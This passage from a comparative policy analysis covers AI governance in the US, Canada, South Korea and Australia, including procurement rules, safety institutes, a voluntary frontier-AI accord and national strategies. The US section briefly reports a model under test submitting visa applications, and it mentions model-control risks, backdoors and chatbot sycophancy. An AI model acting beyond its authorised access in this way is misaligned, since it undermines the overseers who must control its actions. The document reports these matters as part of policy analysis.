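The second pair of memoranda covers how agencies buy AI. M-25-22 replaced M-24-18, and the most visible change is a preference for American-made products. Both presidents had to issue some guidance on buying AI because Congress required it in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. The advice on contracts in M-25-21 is mostly about protecting the government as a customer. Agencies should keep the rights to their data, avoid dependence on one supplier, and stop companies from training commercial products on government data without permission. The contract section leaves out the advice Biden had wanted on labelling AI-generated content and testing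 for discriminatory or deceptive output, though agencies should still test whether vendors' products work in real conditions.

### Getting agencies to use AI

Biden had also wanted agencies to use AI. In the 2023 order, he discouraged them from banning generative AI outright, asked for a faster security approval process for chatbots and coding tools, and told the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government, to make commercial AI easier to obtain.

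In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which each offered their chatbots to agencies for $1 for a year, and with Google, which offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. These prices did not reflect the cost of running the models. The companies presumably hoped that officials would come to rely on the tools before the offers expired. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had warned against such dependence on one supplier four months earlier. Also in August, GSA launched USAi, a shared website where agencies can try models from several companies, which makes it easier to compare products and perhaps to switch.

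The administration's push to adopt AI went beyond office work. In late 2025, Trump's Genesis Mission order directed the Energy Department and other science agencies to adopt AI. Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* that representatives of 24 technology companies attended the mission's first official meeting. In May 2026, the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). That September, Trump signed an order on America.gov, an AI-powered government website for the public.

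The main measure of federal AI use is the inventory that civilian agencies publish each year. Trump created it by executive order in December 2020, and Congress later put it into law. Agencies listed about 700 uses in 2023. The next inventory listed more than 1,700 when OMB first published it in December 2024, and late submissions raised the total above 2,100. The count had therefore roughly tripled before Trump returned to office and before GSA signed any of its cheap agreements.

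Some of that growth came from better reporting, since OMB had given agencies more detailed instructions for 2024. Like Britain's tally of 38 actions out of 50, the count does not measure scale, so a chatbot that thousands of people use every day and a small trial are each one entry. It also leaves out some of the most consequential uses, because the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list theirs individually.

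### How the US AI Safety Institute became US CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST shortly after Biden signed the 2023 order. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Congress had not created the institute, and the order behind it was no longer in force, so the new administration could have closed it without a vote in Congress.

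The administration's language suggested that it might give AI safety less priority. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he kept it as the centre's main subject. US CAISI was to remain industry's main contact in government for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluate risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick added two tasks: assessing foreign AI systems, including any "backdoors" or malicious behaviour, and resisting foreign regulation he considered burdensome to American companies.

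US CAISI stayed in NIST and kept most of its functions, so the change was not a termination by the definition Lewis used in his study of American agencies. It closely resembles Peter Kyle's renaming of AISI four months earlier. The main difference is that US CAISI has only about an eighth of AISI's budget, although most of the leading developers are American. Its small budget makes it depend even more than AISI on what companies choose to share.

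In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let US officials test new models before their public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). US CAISI coordinates the tests for cybersecurity dangers, possible misuse and other threats to national security. Developers thus had a larger role in government testing under Trump than when Biden left office, but their participation was voluntary.

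Companies had their own reasons to value the tests. A government test gives a developer some protection against accusations of recklessness, as well as classified knowledge about weapons that it could not get elsewhere. If the model in *Persistent Unilateral Action* is right, these benefits make the arrangement more likely to last.

### Oversight returns in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. Its aims, quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), are to work with companies to "harden" information systems against external threats and to protect American technology from theft. The order let developers choose to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the government gained no authority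 to approve or block a launch.

The details of the review process were secret. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish them, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The groups praised the administration's efforts but objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. There are good reasons to keep some test results secret, as AISI does, but it is harder to see why the rules should be secret too, since outsiders then can't tell whether the government treats competing companies alike.

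Three weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, internal and external audits, and board oversight, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the public needed to be confident that the technology works as intended.

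At the same event, Trump supported a rapid expansion of data centres. He also told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

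Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up on the accord. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), it is led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. The choice of Ferguson may matter because the commission can act against companies that deceive the public. A company that publicly promises an audit but doesn't carry it out could in principle face a case, even though the promise was voluntary.

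The task force's first work, within days, was to respond to an incident. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Less than two years earlier, Trump had ended the government's right to know about dangerous test results when he revoked the 2023 order.

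On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: attacks on computer systems and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The first two are familiar security subjects, while the third is close to what Biden had meant by models that evade human control.

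The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the task force and agreed to five. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

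According to Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the controls should monitor the "alignment" of models, so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". "Alignment" means that a model does what its developers intend. The administration had avoided the word "safety" in early 2025, but it was now using the term researchers use for the problem.

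The promises are easier to keep than they sound. A company can meet the first deadline by hiring an auditor, and Stan notes that the audit itself has no deadline. The companies also write the minimum standards and choose and pay their auditors. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets standards for those audits and a public board inspects the auditors' work, while AI models have no comparable system.

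### Why the same president changed course

Trump was president and his party controlled Congress throughout the period from his revocation of Biden's order to the accord, so no election could explain the change.

New capabilities are a better explanation. The May testing agreements and the June order came within two months of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos because of its hacking ability, and both concentrated on cybersecurity. A model that can break into computer systems threatens banks, power companies and the military, which any administration wants to protect. Trump's officials had also never stopped talking about national security, so they could respond to the danger in those terms without conceding that Biden had been right about "safety".

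The visa incident came after the accord and so cannot have caused it, but it may have made the task force more likely to demand reports. The companies also had reasons to want a voluntary federal accord, which gives them an argument against stricter state laws and a say in any rules that follow.

Burnham's government changed direction in the same autumn, and his proposed Manchester Compact includes independent checks like the accord's audits. Two governments from opposite ends of politics moved towards oversight within weeks of each other, which suggests that the technology drove the change more than either leader did. But Burnham wants governments to agree on common principles, while Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety even after making progress with Xi Jinping at a summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

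### Continuity and its limits

Several observers thought from the start that less had changed than Trump's language suggested. Brookings traced the rules for federal agencies to his first term, when two orders set risk-based principles and created the inventories. Biden built on those orders, and Trump's officials then revised Biden's rules. The trade publication MeriTalk likewise found that the 2025 memoranda had largely the same goals as the ones they replaced.

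Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, made a similar argument about foreign policy. Trump began restricting China's access to advanced semiconductors in 2020, Biden's Commerce Department expanded the controls four times, and Trump's second administration signalled that it would simplify them without abolishing them. Both presidents wanted American influence over technical standards, and both kept some channels of communication with Beijing open. Siddiqui and colleagues thought the most notable change so far was in framing, especially the avoidance of the word "safety". But they were writing in the administration's first months, before they could know what it would do.

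The accord has a precedent under Biden, who obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in 2023, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more joined that year, and Apple followed in July 2024. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Three years later, the companies have dates for hiring auditors, which is an improvement, but they still lack accountability. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, are not among the six companies in the current accord.

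The first argument against continuity is that developers' duties changed. Biden first used voluntary commitments, then added a legal requirement to report. Trump removed that requirement and has not replaced it with another. Under the accord, an auditor's findings go to the company that hired the auditor, whereas Biden had required companies to send the results of their own tests to the government.

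International policy also changed in substance. Biden's government had launched the network of AI safety institutes and signed the Bletchley Declaration. Under Trump, the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and a year later it used the summit in India to advocate "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Trump's government also began trying to stop American states from regulating AI, which Biden's had not done. Without a comprehensive federal law, a state law may be the only binding rule a developer faces, so this effort could matter more than Trump's changes to federal memoranda.

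The evidence supports the continuity argument for the government's own use of AI, but mostly not for the companies that build it. Congress had passed laws requiring agencies to keep inventories of AI and follow rules when buying it, and officials in every agency already had jobs built around those requirements. But Congress had passed no law specifically to require companies to report on frontier models, so the president could end that duty without its approval.

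Open Magazine reported in the autumn that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. As of early December 2026, the accord had none, so the next president could abandon it without revoking anything.

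## Canada under Mark Carney

Mark Carney, who had run the central banks of both Canada and Britain, replaced Justin Trudeau as Liberal leader and prime minister in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office. He won an election soon afterwards, keeping the Liberals in power. Carney then cut the public service while paying for it to use more AI. Canada's plan for AI in government predates his premiership, however, and its safety institute has kept its name and is due to receive more money, so the resemblance to Britain's turn from safety to adoption is limited.

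### What Trudeau left

Trudeau's government had proposed a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of a larger privacy bill. It would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The bill was still before Parliament in January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the session, which in Canada cancels unfinished government bills. Carney therefore inherited no AI law and only had to decide whether to reintroduce the proposed act.

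The Canadian AI Safety Institute was already operating and did not depend on the bill. It studies emerging risks and evaluates models, and it was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes.

Carney also inherited a finished plan for AI in the public service. Officials began work on it in May 2024, according to The Logic, a business news site. In January 2025 Ginette Petitpas Taylor, the minister in charge of government administration, linked it to the efficiency aims of the previous autumn's economic statement (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Statement from the President of the Treasury Board on advancing digital government*, 2025). She launched the strategy on 4 March (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first-ever Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the federal public service*, 2025), days before Carney took office.

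The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* already promoted adoption, describing AI as a way to automate routine tasks and make the public service more productive. The Logic reported that departments would have to come up with AI projects and consider using AI whenever they designed a new programme. A central unit would track whether the tools improved efficiency and service, and a public register would list the systems in use.

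Carney's ministers kept this strategy. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), their prepared answer for Parliament, still named it in June 2026 as the guide for AI in government and cited the register as proof of transparency.

### A minister for AI, and a smaller public service

Carney appointed Evan Solomon as minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, a post that Trudeau's cabinet did not have. Solomon speaks on AI safety and is also responsible for the federal development agency that promotes business in southern Ontario.

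Solomon repeats his case for adoption throughout the national strategy he published in June 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) asserts that the benefits of AI come from using it and that people will not use what they do not trust, so safety rules are "not a brake on innovation". Labour had moved towards the same argument in Britain the year before. The argument is reasonable, but it favours protections that users notice, such as labels on AI-generated images, over precautions against severe risks that most users never encounter.

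He also wants the tools to be Canadian. In July 2026 Solomon argued for "sovereign" digital alternatives in *Q&A* (Nichols, 2026). The strategy commits the federal government to becoming an "anchor customer" for domestic firms, and it singles out Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses and governments. British and American ministers had turned mainly to large American developers. Buying from domestic firms reduces dependence on foreign suppliers, but a department that favours a local product may pay more or get a weaker product.

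The cuts came with Carney's first budget, in November 2025. Global Government Forum's *Canada Budget sets out plans to modernise government* reported that Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne wanted to save C$60 billion over five years and would create an Office of Digital Transformation to lead AI adoption across government. The Logic's *Budget shows what Carney's big promises will cost* grouped the office with several other new bodies that bypass existing ones, which Carney evidently thought unworkable.

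According to the same article, the government planned to remove 16,000 existing jobs, as well as 1,000 executives, through early retirement and other cuts. Canadian HR Reporter's *Budget 2025* put the loss at 40,000 jobs. The larger figure appears to include jobs lost between the peak of federal employment and the budget.

The spending review behind these savings gave departments targets of up to 15% over three years. AI was one way to meet them, but in at least some cases a minor one. According to the budget's annex on savings, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator will use AI in its spam reporting centre. The department responsible for culture was to save money through measures that don't need AI, such as replacing old payment systems and closing a store of gifts that ministers and senior officials give away.

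Carney cut budgets before AI had freed staff time, whereas British ministers had left open whether anyone would cut them afterward. The Canadian government will therefore save money whether or not the tools work, but if they don't, the public will get worse services from fewer people. A fall in spending will also not be evidence that AI caused it.

The second budget, in November 2026, continued in the same direction. Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*, reported that it included C$1 billion for AI in departments and services, while the government remained on course to shrink the public service by 10% by 2029. The government also planned a new organisation to lead AI adoption, a year after giving that task to the Office of Digital Transformation.

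### The strategy and the consultation

Solomon had promised the national strategy by the end of 2025, according to National Post's *Read the full text of Canada's 2026 spring economic update* (2026). Carney launched it in Toronto on 4 June 2026. It builds on Canada's 2017 strategy, which concentrated on research and talent, and keeps the three research institutes that strategy supported, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The new strategy is mainly concerned with the use of AI. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the government wants 60% to do so by 2034.

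The strategy followed a 30-day public consultation in October 2025, which drew more than 11,300 respondents, according to Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada's National AI Strategy*. A 28-member task force also gave advice. In the foreword, Solomon writes that Canadians asked for a "pragmatic and prudent approach" and want AI that is safe, reliable and sovereign. This is the government's reading of submissions from people who chose to respond, and these requests are so general that almost any strategy could claim to satisfy them.

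Canada's AI strategy cites survey results showing that 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society, 36% think it is harmful, and half regard it as a threat to humanity. It also cites an international study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems and 44th for training and literacy. The government concludes that low trust and low literacy are holding back adoption, so it offers free training to everyone. The same results could also support stricter rules, since people who learn more about a technology do not always come to trust it.

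### Compute, adoption and safety

The table compares the main sums. The budget figure for infrastructure comes from Unpublished's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* (2025).

| Purpose | Item | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Public AI infrastructure (2025 budget) | C$925.6 million |
| Compute | Computing for smaller companies (2026 strategy) | C$700 million |
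| Public-sector adoption | AI in departments and services (2026 budget) | C$1 billion |
| Business adoption | Regional programmes (2026 strategy) | C$500 million |
| Business adoption | Financing from a state-owned bank (2026 strategy) | C$500 million |
| Industry subsidy | Growth fund that can buy shares in AI companies (2026 strategy) | C$500 million |
| Safety | Expansion of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (2026 strategy) | C$50 million |

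The sums cover different periods, and the strategy does not state the period for many of its own. It also mentions more than C$2 billion of existing investment in compute, much of it promised under Trudeau, which may overlap with the first item. But the differences between the sums are too large for these problems to explain. The government is putting twenty times as much into AI for its own departments as into expanding the safety institute. Excluding the bank financing, the programmes for which the strategy gives a figure total about C$2.4 billion, and the institute receives about 2% of that.

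The whole C$50 million is also less than half of what Britain's AISI receives in one year. Canada has few frontier developers to test, but its institute has to understand the same American and Chinese models as Britain's.

The strategy also includes safety measures with no stated budget. It promises to work with frontier companies against cyber and national security threats, and to support research into models that are safe by design. It praises LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio that is building AI to oversee other AI systems.

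As in Britain, the safety budget is so small that cutting it could not have paid for AI adoption. The institute's new funding is less than a tenth of one per cent of the C$60 billion that Carney set out to save. Defence is a larger competing demand on public money. *Chapter 5* (Government of Canada, 2026), part of the 2026 budget, describes the largest increase in military spending since the Second World War, from 2% of national income towards 4% within the decade. A government planning such an increase has to look for savings elsewhere, whatever it thinks about AI.

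### Two bills, neither about frontier models

The strategy calls for a "safety-first approach grounded in law", but it does not revive Trudeau's AI act. The laws it proposes concern privacy and online safety. *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that ministers introduced bills on both within about two weeks of the launch, together with a ban on social media for children under 16.

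Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, deals most directly with AI. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce the risk that their chatbots pass on harmful content, and have procedures for users who mention suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Parliament rose for the summer soon afterwards without passing the bill.

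If the bill passes, frontier developers that also run chatbots will have a binding duty in Canada covering what those chatbots tell users. The reported measures would not require developers to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or to tell the government if it can. Ministers moved fastest on a harm that voters already recognised, as Labour did with its deepfake offence in Britain.

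### Objections and replies

The National Union of Public and General Employees (NUPGE) criticized the strategy for lacking strong legislation. In NUPGE's *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026), the union's president, Bert Blundon, compared the plan to playing hockey a player short, always defending and never moving forward. The government introduced Bill C-34 the next day. The bill partly answered the complaint by addressing the conduct of chatbots, but that was not the union's main concern. The strategy says workers should help shape how employers adopt AI but gives them no power to do so.

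After the 2026 budget, the Public Service Alliance of Canada, the largest union of federal employees, complained in *You can’t build a strong Canada without strong public services* that the government was making promises while cutting the jobs of the people who would have to deliver them. According to the strategy, AI will relieve public servants of administrative work, and humans will oversee meaningful decisions. This reassurance is less convincing because the strategy's chapter on public services does not mention the job cuts, which will leave fewer staff to do the overseeing.

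Others found the strategy vague. Conservatives and independent experts called it "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026) made the same point about safety. The jobs forecast supports this criticism, since one page of the strategy promises to help create "up to 250,000" jobs by 2031 and another projects "over 250,000". The government defends the strategy by saying that AI changes too quickly for a fixed plan and that it will keep updating this one. That could justify leaving out a timetable for research, but not for a bill or a budget.

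Safety researchers were milder about Bill C-34. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step whose value would depend on the details. Ridder (2026) reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* that Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted the government to do more to counter sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

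Communities near proposed data centres raised different concerns, about noise, electricity and water. Solomon said the government understood these concerns, and he published a plan for such sites, according to Global News' *Ottawa lays out plan for AI data centres as community backlash grows*.

### Safety returns in the autumn

On 22 September 2026 Solomon talked to other G7 ministers about an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija (2026), in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The next day, The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) reported that Carney had already raised the idea with other leaders. By 3 December Solomon was telling reporters at a cybersecurity conference that the world needed such an organisation very quickly (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech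 stability board is urgent*).

Solomon's language was broader at home. In November he said that the "number one priority is Canadian safety", then listed children, privacy and data (quoted in Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). That month's budget also emphasized online safety and privacy. By then, concern about frontier AI had led to diplomacy but had not imposed any duty on developers.

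### What can be traced to Carney

The push to use AI in the public service began under Trudeau, who left a finished strategy with requirements for departments. Carney added money, a minister and new central bodies. His clearest change to the programme's purpose was to tie it to a much smaller workforce. Trudeau's ministers had also talked about efficiency, but Carney's ministers gave departments savings targets and announced how many jobs would be eliminated.

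It is harder to tell how much of that was Carney's personal choice. Any Liberal successor would have faced weak productivity, American tariffs and pressure to spend more on defence. The tariffs also help explain the insistence on Canadian suppliers, and a prime minister less interested in industrial policy might well have insisted on them too in 2025.

Trudeau and Carney share responsibility for the missing AI law, since Trudeau let it die and Carney's government chose narrower bills in its place. Both governments were Liberal, so this was a change of mind within the party rather than a victory for opponents of regulation. Some American and British politicians had been suspected of attacking their countries' safety institutes to look different from their predecessors. Carney did not need to do this, and he enlarged Canada's institute and kept "safety" in its name.

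The call for international oversight came in the same weeks as Burnham's speech at the United Nations and Trump's accord, so events outside Canada probably prompted it. Its form seems to be Carney's own, because a "tech stability board" recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries and which Carney chaired for seven years after the 2008 crisis. The Financial Stability Board cannot compel its members either, but they have national regulators with legal powers to carry out what they agree. Canada does not yet have such a regulator for frontier AI.

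## South Korea and Australia as comparisons

South Korea changed both its president and its governing party in 2025 but did not turn from AI safety towards adoption, which suggests that a new government is not enough to cause that shift. The conservative president Yoon Suk Yeol, whose government had co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, declared martial law that December and lost office over it. In June 2025 voters elected Lee Jae-myung of the liberal Democratic Party. Australia shows that a country's AI strategy can also shift without a change of government. Anthony Albanese's Labor government won re-election in May 2025, replaced its industry minister, and by December had dropped the AI rules it had proposed before the vote.

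### A Korean law that outlasted the president

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 with 260 votes, according to Seoulz's *Korea Leads Global AI Governance With Landmark Basic Act* (2026). No party held close to 260 of the Assembly's 300 seats, so members of both Yoon's party and Lee's must have voted for it. Lawmakers had suspended Yoon from office twelve days earlier. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, which left Lee's government to finish the detailed rules and decide how strictly to enforce them.

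The law both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the regulation into three tracks: transparency about generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader governance duties.

Article 32 contains the frontier rules, which cover "high-performance" systems. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* puts the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, the figure Joe Biden used in his 2023 order. Developers of systems above it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Biden's order only required companies to report on such risks, so the Korean duty is stricter on paper.

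Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, for example in health care, hiring or lending. A company must determine whether its system is high-impact and, if so, manage the risks and ensure that people can supervise it. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both sets of rules. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) confirms that foreign companies are also covered.

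The Act's penalties are mild, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reported just before the Act took effect that the government would wait at least a year before imposing fines or opening fact-finding investigations. The International Trade Administration, the US export agency, reports an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations.

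AlgeriaTech, by contrast, warns companies that only the fines are on hold and that officials can still investigate, demand data and order a service to stop. The two accounts are compatible because the Act gives the science ministry those powers, but the ministry has announced that it will mostly not use the power to investigate during the first year. A company that relied on the announcement would be depending on the ministry's discretion.

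The evidence is mostly against reading the delay as a quiet retreat, in which a government declines to enforce a law it dislikes but can't easily repeal. Lee's officials raised the possibility of a grace period in a draft decree of September 2025, to spare companies confusion. Six months after the Act took effect, businesses were indeed still unsure how to tell whether a system was high-impact, the Korean business daily Edaily reported in *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The ministry also opened a help desk and published guidelines, including one on the safety of advanced AI, which would have been wasted effort if it meant to let the law lapse. When the Assembly revised the Act on 30 December 2025, it kept to the planned start three weeks later, according to Werner's *South Korea’s Revised AI Basic Act to Take Effect January 22* (2026).

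Amazon's cloud business has praised the South Korean law's emphasis on guidance over punishment as a model for other countries, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). Amazon would have to follow such rules, so its approval is better evidence that companies find them light than that they work. The rules will be properly tested only after January 2027, when the ministry can begin to issue fines.

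### Korea's AI budget

In November 2025 Lee asked the Assembly for 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) to spend on AI in 2026, three times the previous year's sum. Of this, 7.5 trillion won was for infrastructure and training people, and 2.6 trillion won was for getting industry, households and public services to use AI.

Lee presented this as a way to make South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. The same budget raised total government spending by about 8%, so he was not looking for savings. The plans for public administration fit the industrial aim. Edaily reported that, since 21 July 2026, an amendment to the AI Basic Act has required public bodies to consider AI products and services first. The rule gives AI companies a customer, but whether it also saves taxpayers money depends on what the public bodies would otherwise have bought.

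South Korea therefore gave safety work a stronger legal basis while increasing funding for AI adoption. The companies that made safety promises in Seoul in 2024 did so voluntarily, but the Act places legal duties on the largest developers. It also provides for a national AI safety institute, giving the Korean institute the kind of legal basis that British ministers promised AISI but never delivered. This does not guarantee the institute a budget, and in Canada safety research has remained a small part of a large AI programme.

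### Australia proposes guardrails and drops them

In September 2024 Ed Husic, Australia's industry minister, published a proposal to regulate high-risk AI. It defined high risk, listed ten mandatory "guardrails" and set out three ways to put them into law, according to AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. The guardrails included testing, human oversight and record-keeping, and they would have applied to advanced general-purpose models as well as to uses such as hiring. The legal options ranged from amending existing laws to passing a single AI act. AMTIL reported that Husic said Australians wanted some protection in case AI went wrong.

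On 13 December 2024, five months before the election, Treasurer Jim Chalmers asked the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, for reforms that would raise productivity. Productivity growth in the decade to 2020 had been the slowest in 60 years. One of the commission's five inquiries was about data and digital technology, and its conclusions became the main official argument against Husic's plan.

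Husic lost his cabinet post after the election in a dispute between Labor factions over how to share out ministries, not over AI. Tim Ayres replaced him. In August 2025 the Commission's interim report recommended pausing all work on the guardrails, according to the law firm Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). Chalmers had already described the government as "overwhelmingly focused on capabilities and opportunities, not just guardrails", as quoted in the National Law Review's *Australian Privacy Law* (2025).

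The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), argues that existing laws that apply to any technology already cover much of the harm people fear from AI. It concludes that regulators should assess how much risk each use of AI adds to the status quo, check whether existing rules can handle it, and amend those rules if they can't. New laws specific to AI would be a last resort, for uses where neither an amended rule nor a technology-neutral one would work. The Commission named Husic's guardrails and the European Union's AI Act as examples of what to avoid, because both apply to the whole economy.

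The Commission was drawing on a forecast that AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over the next decade, though with considerable uncertainty. It thought badly designed rules could stifle some of that gain. But showing that the guardrails were not worth adopting would also require estimates of how much of the gain, and how much harm, they would have prevented.

Few of the critics wanted an act on the European model. The Law Council of Australia's *Harnessing data and digital technology* supported the review of gaps in existing law and agreed that AI-specific laws should be a last resort. It opposed only the pause, because AI was changing and spreading so quickly. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* also accepted that the reviews were important, but warned that waiting for them could expose people to significant harm. The disagreement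 was mainly about what to do until the reviews were finished. The critics had a good point there, since in December 2025 the Commission itself was still urging the government to begin some of them.

The government sided with the Commission. Its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 kept existing law as the foundation and offered no standalone AI act (MLex, *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms*, 2025). Johnson judged that business had got what it wanted, though the plan also made some concessions to unions (*Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, 2025). The legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called it "a major reversal". The Greens senator David Shoebridge objected to "glib assurances that pretend our existing laws are up to the task" (Australian Mining Review, *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails*).

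### A safety institute and a plan for the public service

The plan that shelved the guardrails also confirmed A$29.9 million for an Australian AI Safety Institute, which the government had announced a week earlier. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the institute as studying both "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how companies train them, and "downstream" harms to people who encounter the models. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* reported that a trade union leader hoped the institute would hold technology companies to account. It can do so only by advising ministers and regulators, who decide what to do with its findings.

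The government made one safety commitment and dropped another within about a week. The institute opened in early 2026, and by July it had begun testing frontier systems and set up alignment research with CSIRO, the national science agency, according to Rowland, Wells and colleagues in *AI Consumer safety priorities*. After the election, Australia had more staff and research devoted to AI safety, but the government was promising less legislation.

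Three weeks before the national plan, the finance minister, Katy Gallagher, had launched a separate plan for AI in the public service. It has far more money. The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing for the minister, gives the total as A$225.2 million over four years:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shared AI platform and a secure assistant for staff | A$166.4 million |
| Central team to speed up adoption | A$28.9 million |
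| Training and workforce planning | A$22.1 million |
| Governance, including a committee on high-risk uses | A$7.7 million |

That is more than seven times what the safety institute received. The governance line alone equals a quarter of the institute's funding, so some of the spending on adoption pays for oversight. Gallagher said that the first thing people mention when government adopts new technology is Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. She promised that the committee would review every high-risk use of AI in the public service, though the briefing describes the committee's advice as non-binding.

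In *Launch of the AI Plan for the Australian Public Service*, Gallagher (2025) told public servants that the government did not see AI "as a way of replacing people", and that they would get better tools and more time for work that needs judgement. The election partly explains why she did not present the plan as a way to save money. The size of the public service had been a main issue in the campaign, and Labor had won by defending it, so presenting AI as a way to shrink it six months later would have been awkward. In Canada, where Mark Carney had made no such defence, ministers paired AI with job cuts in the same month as Gallagher's launch.

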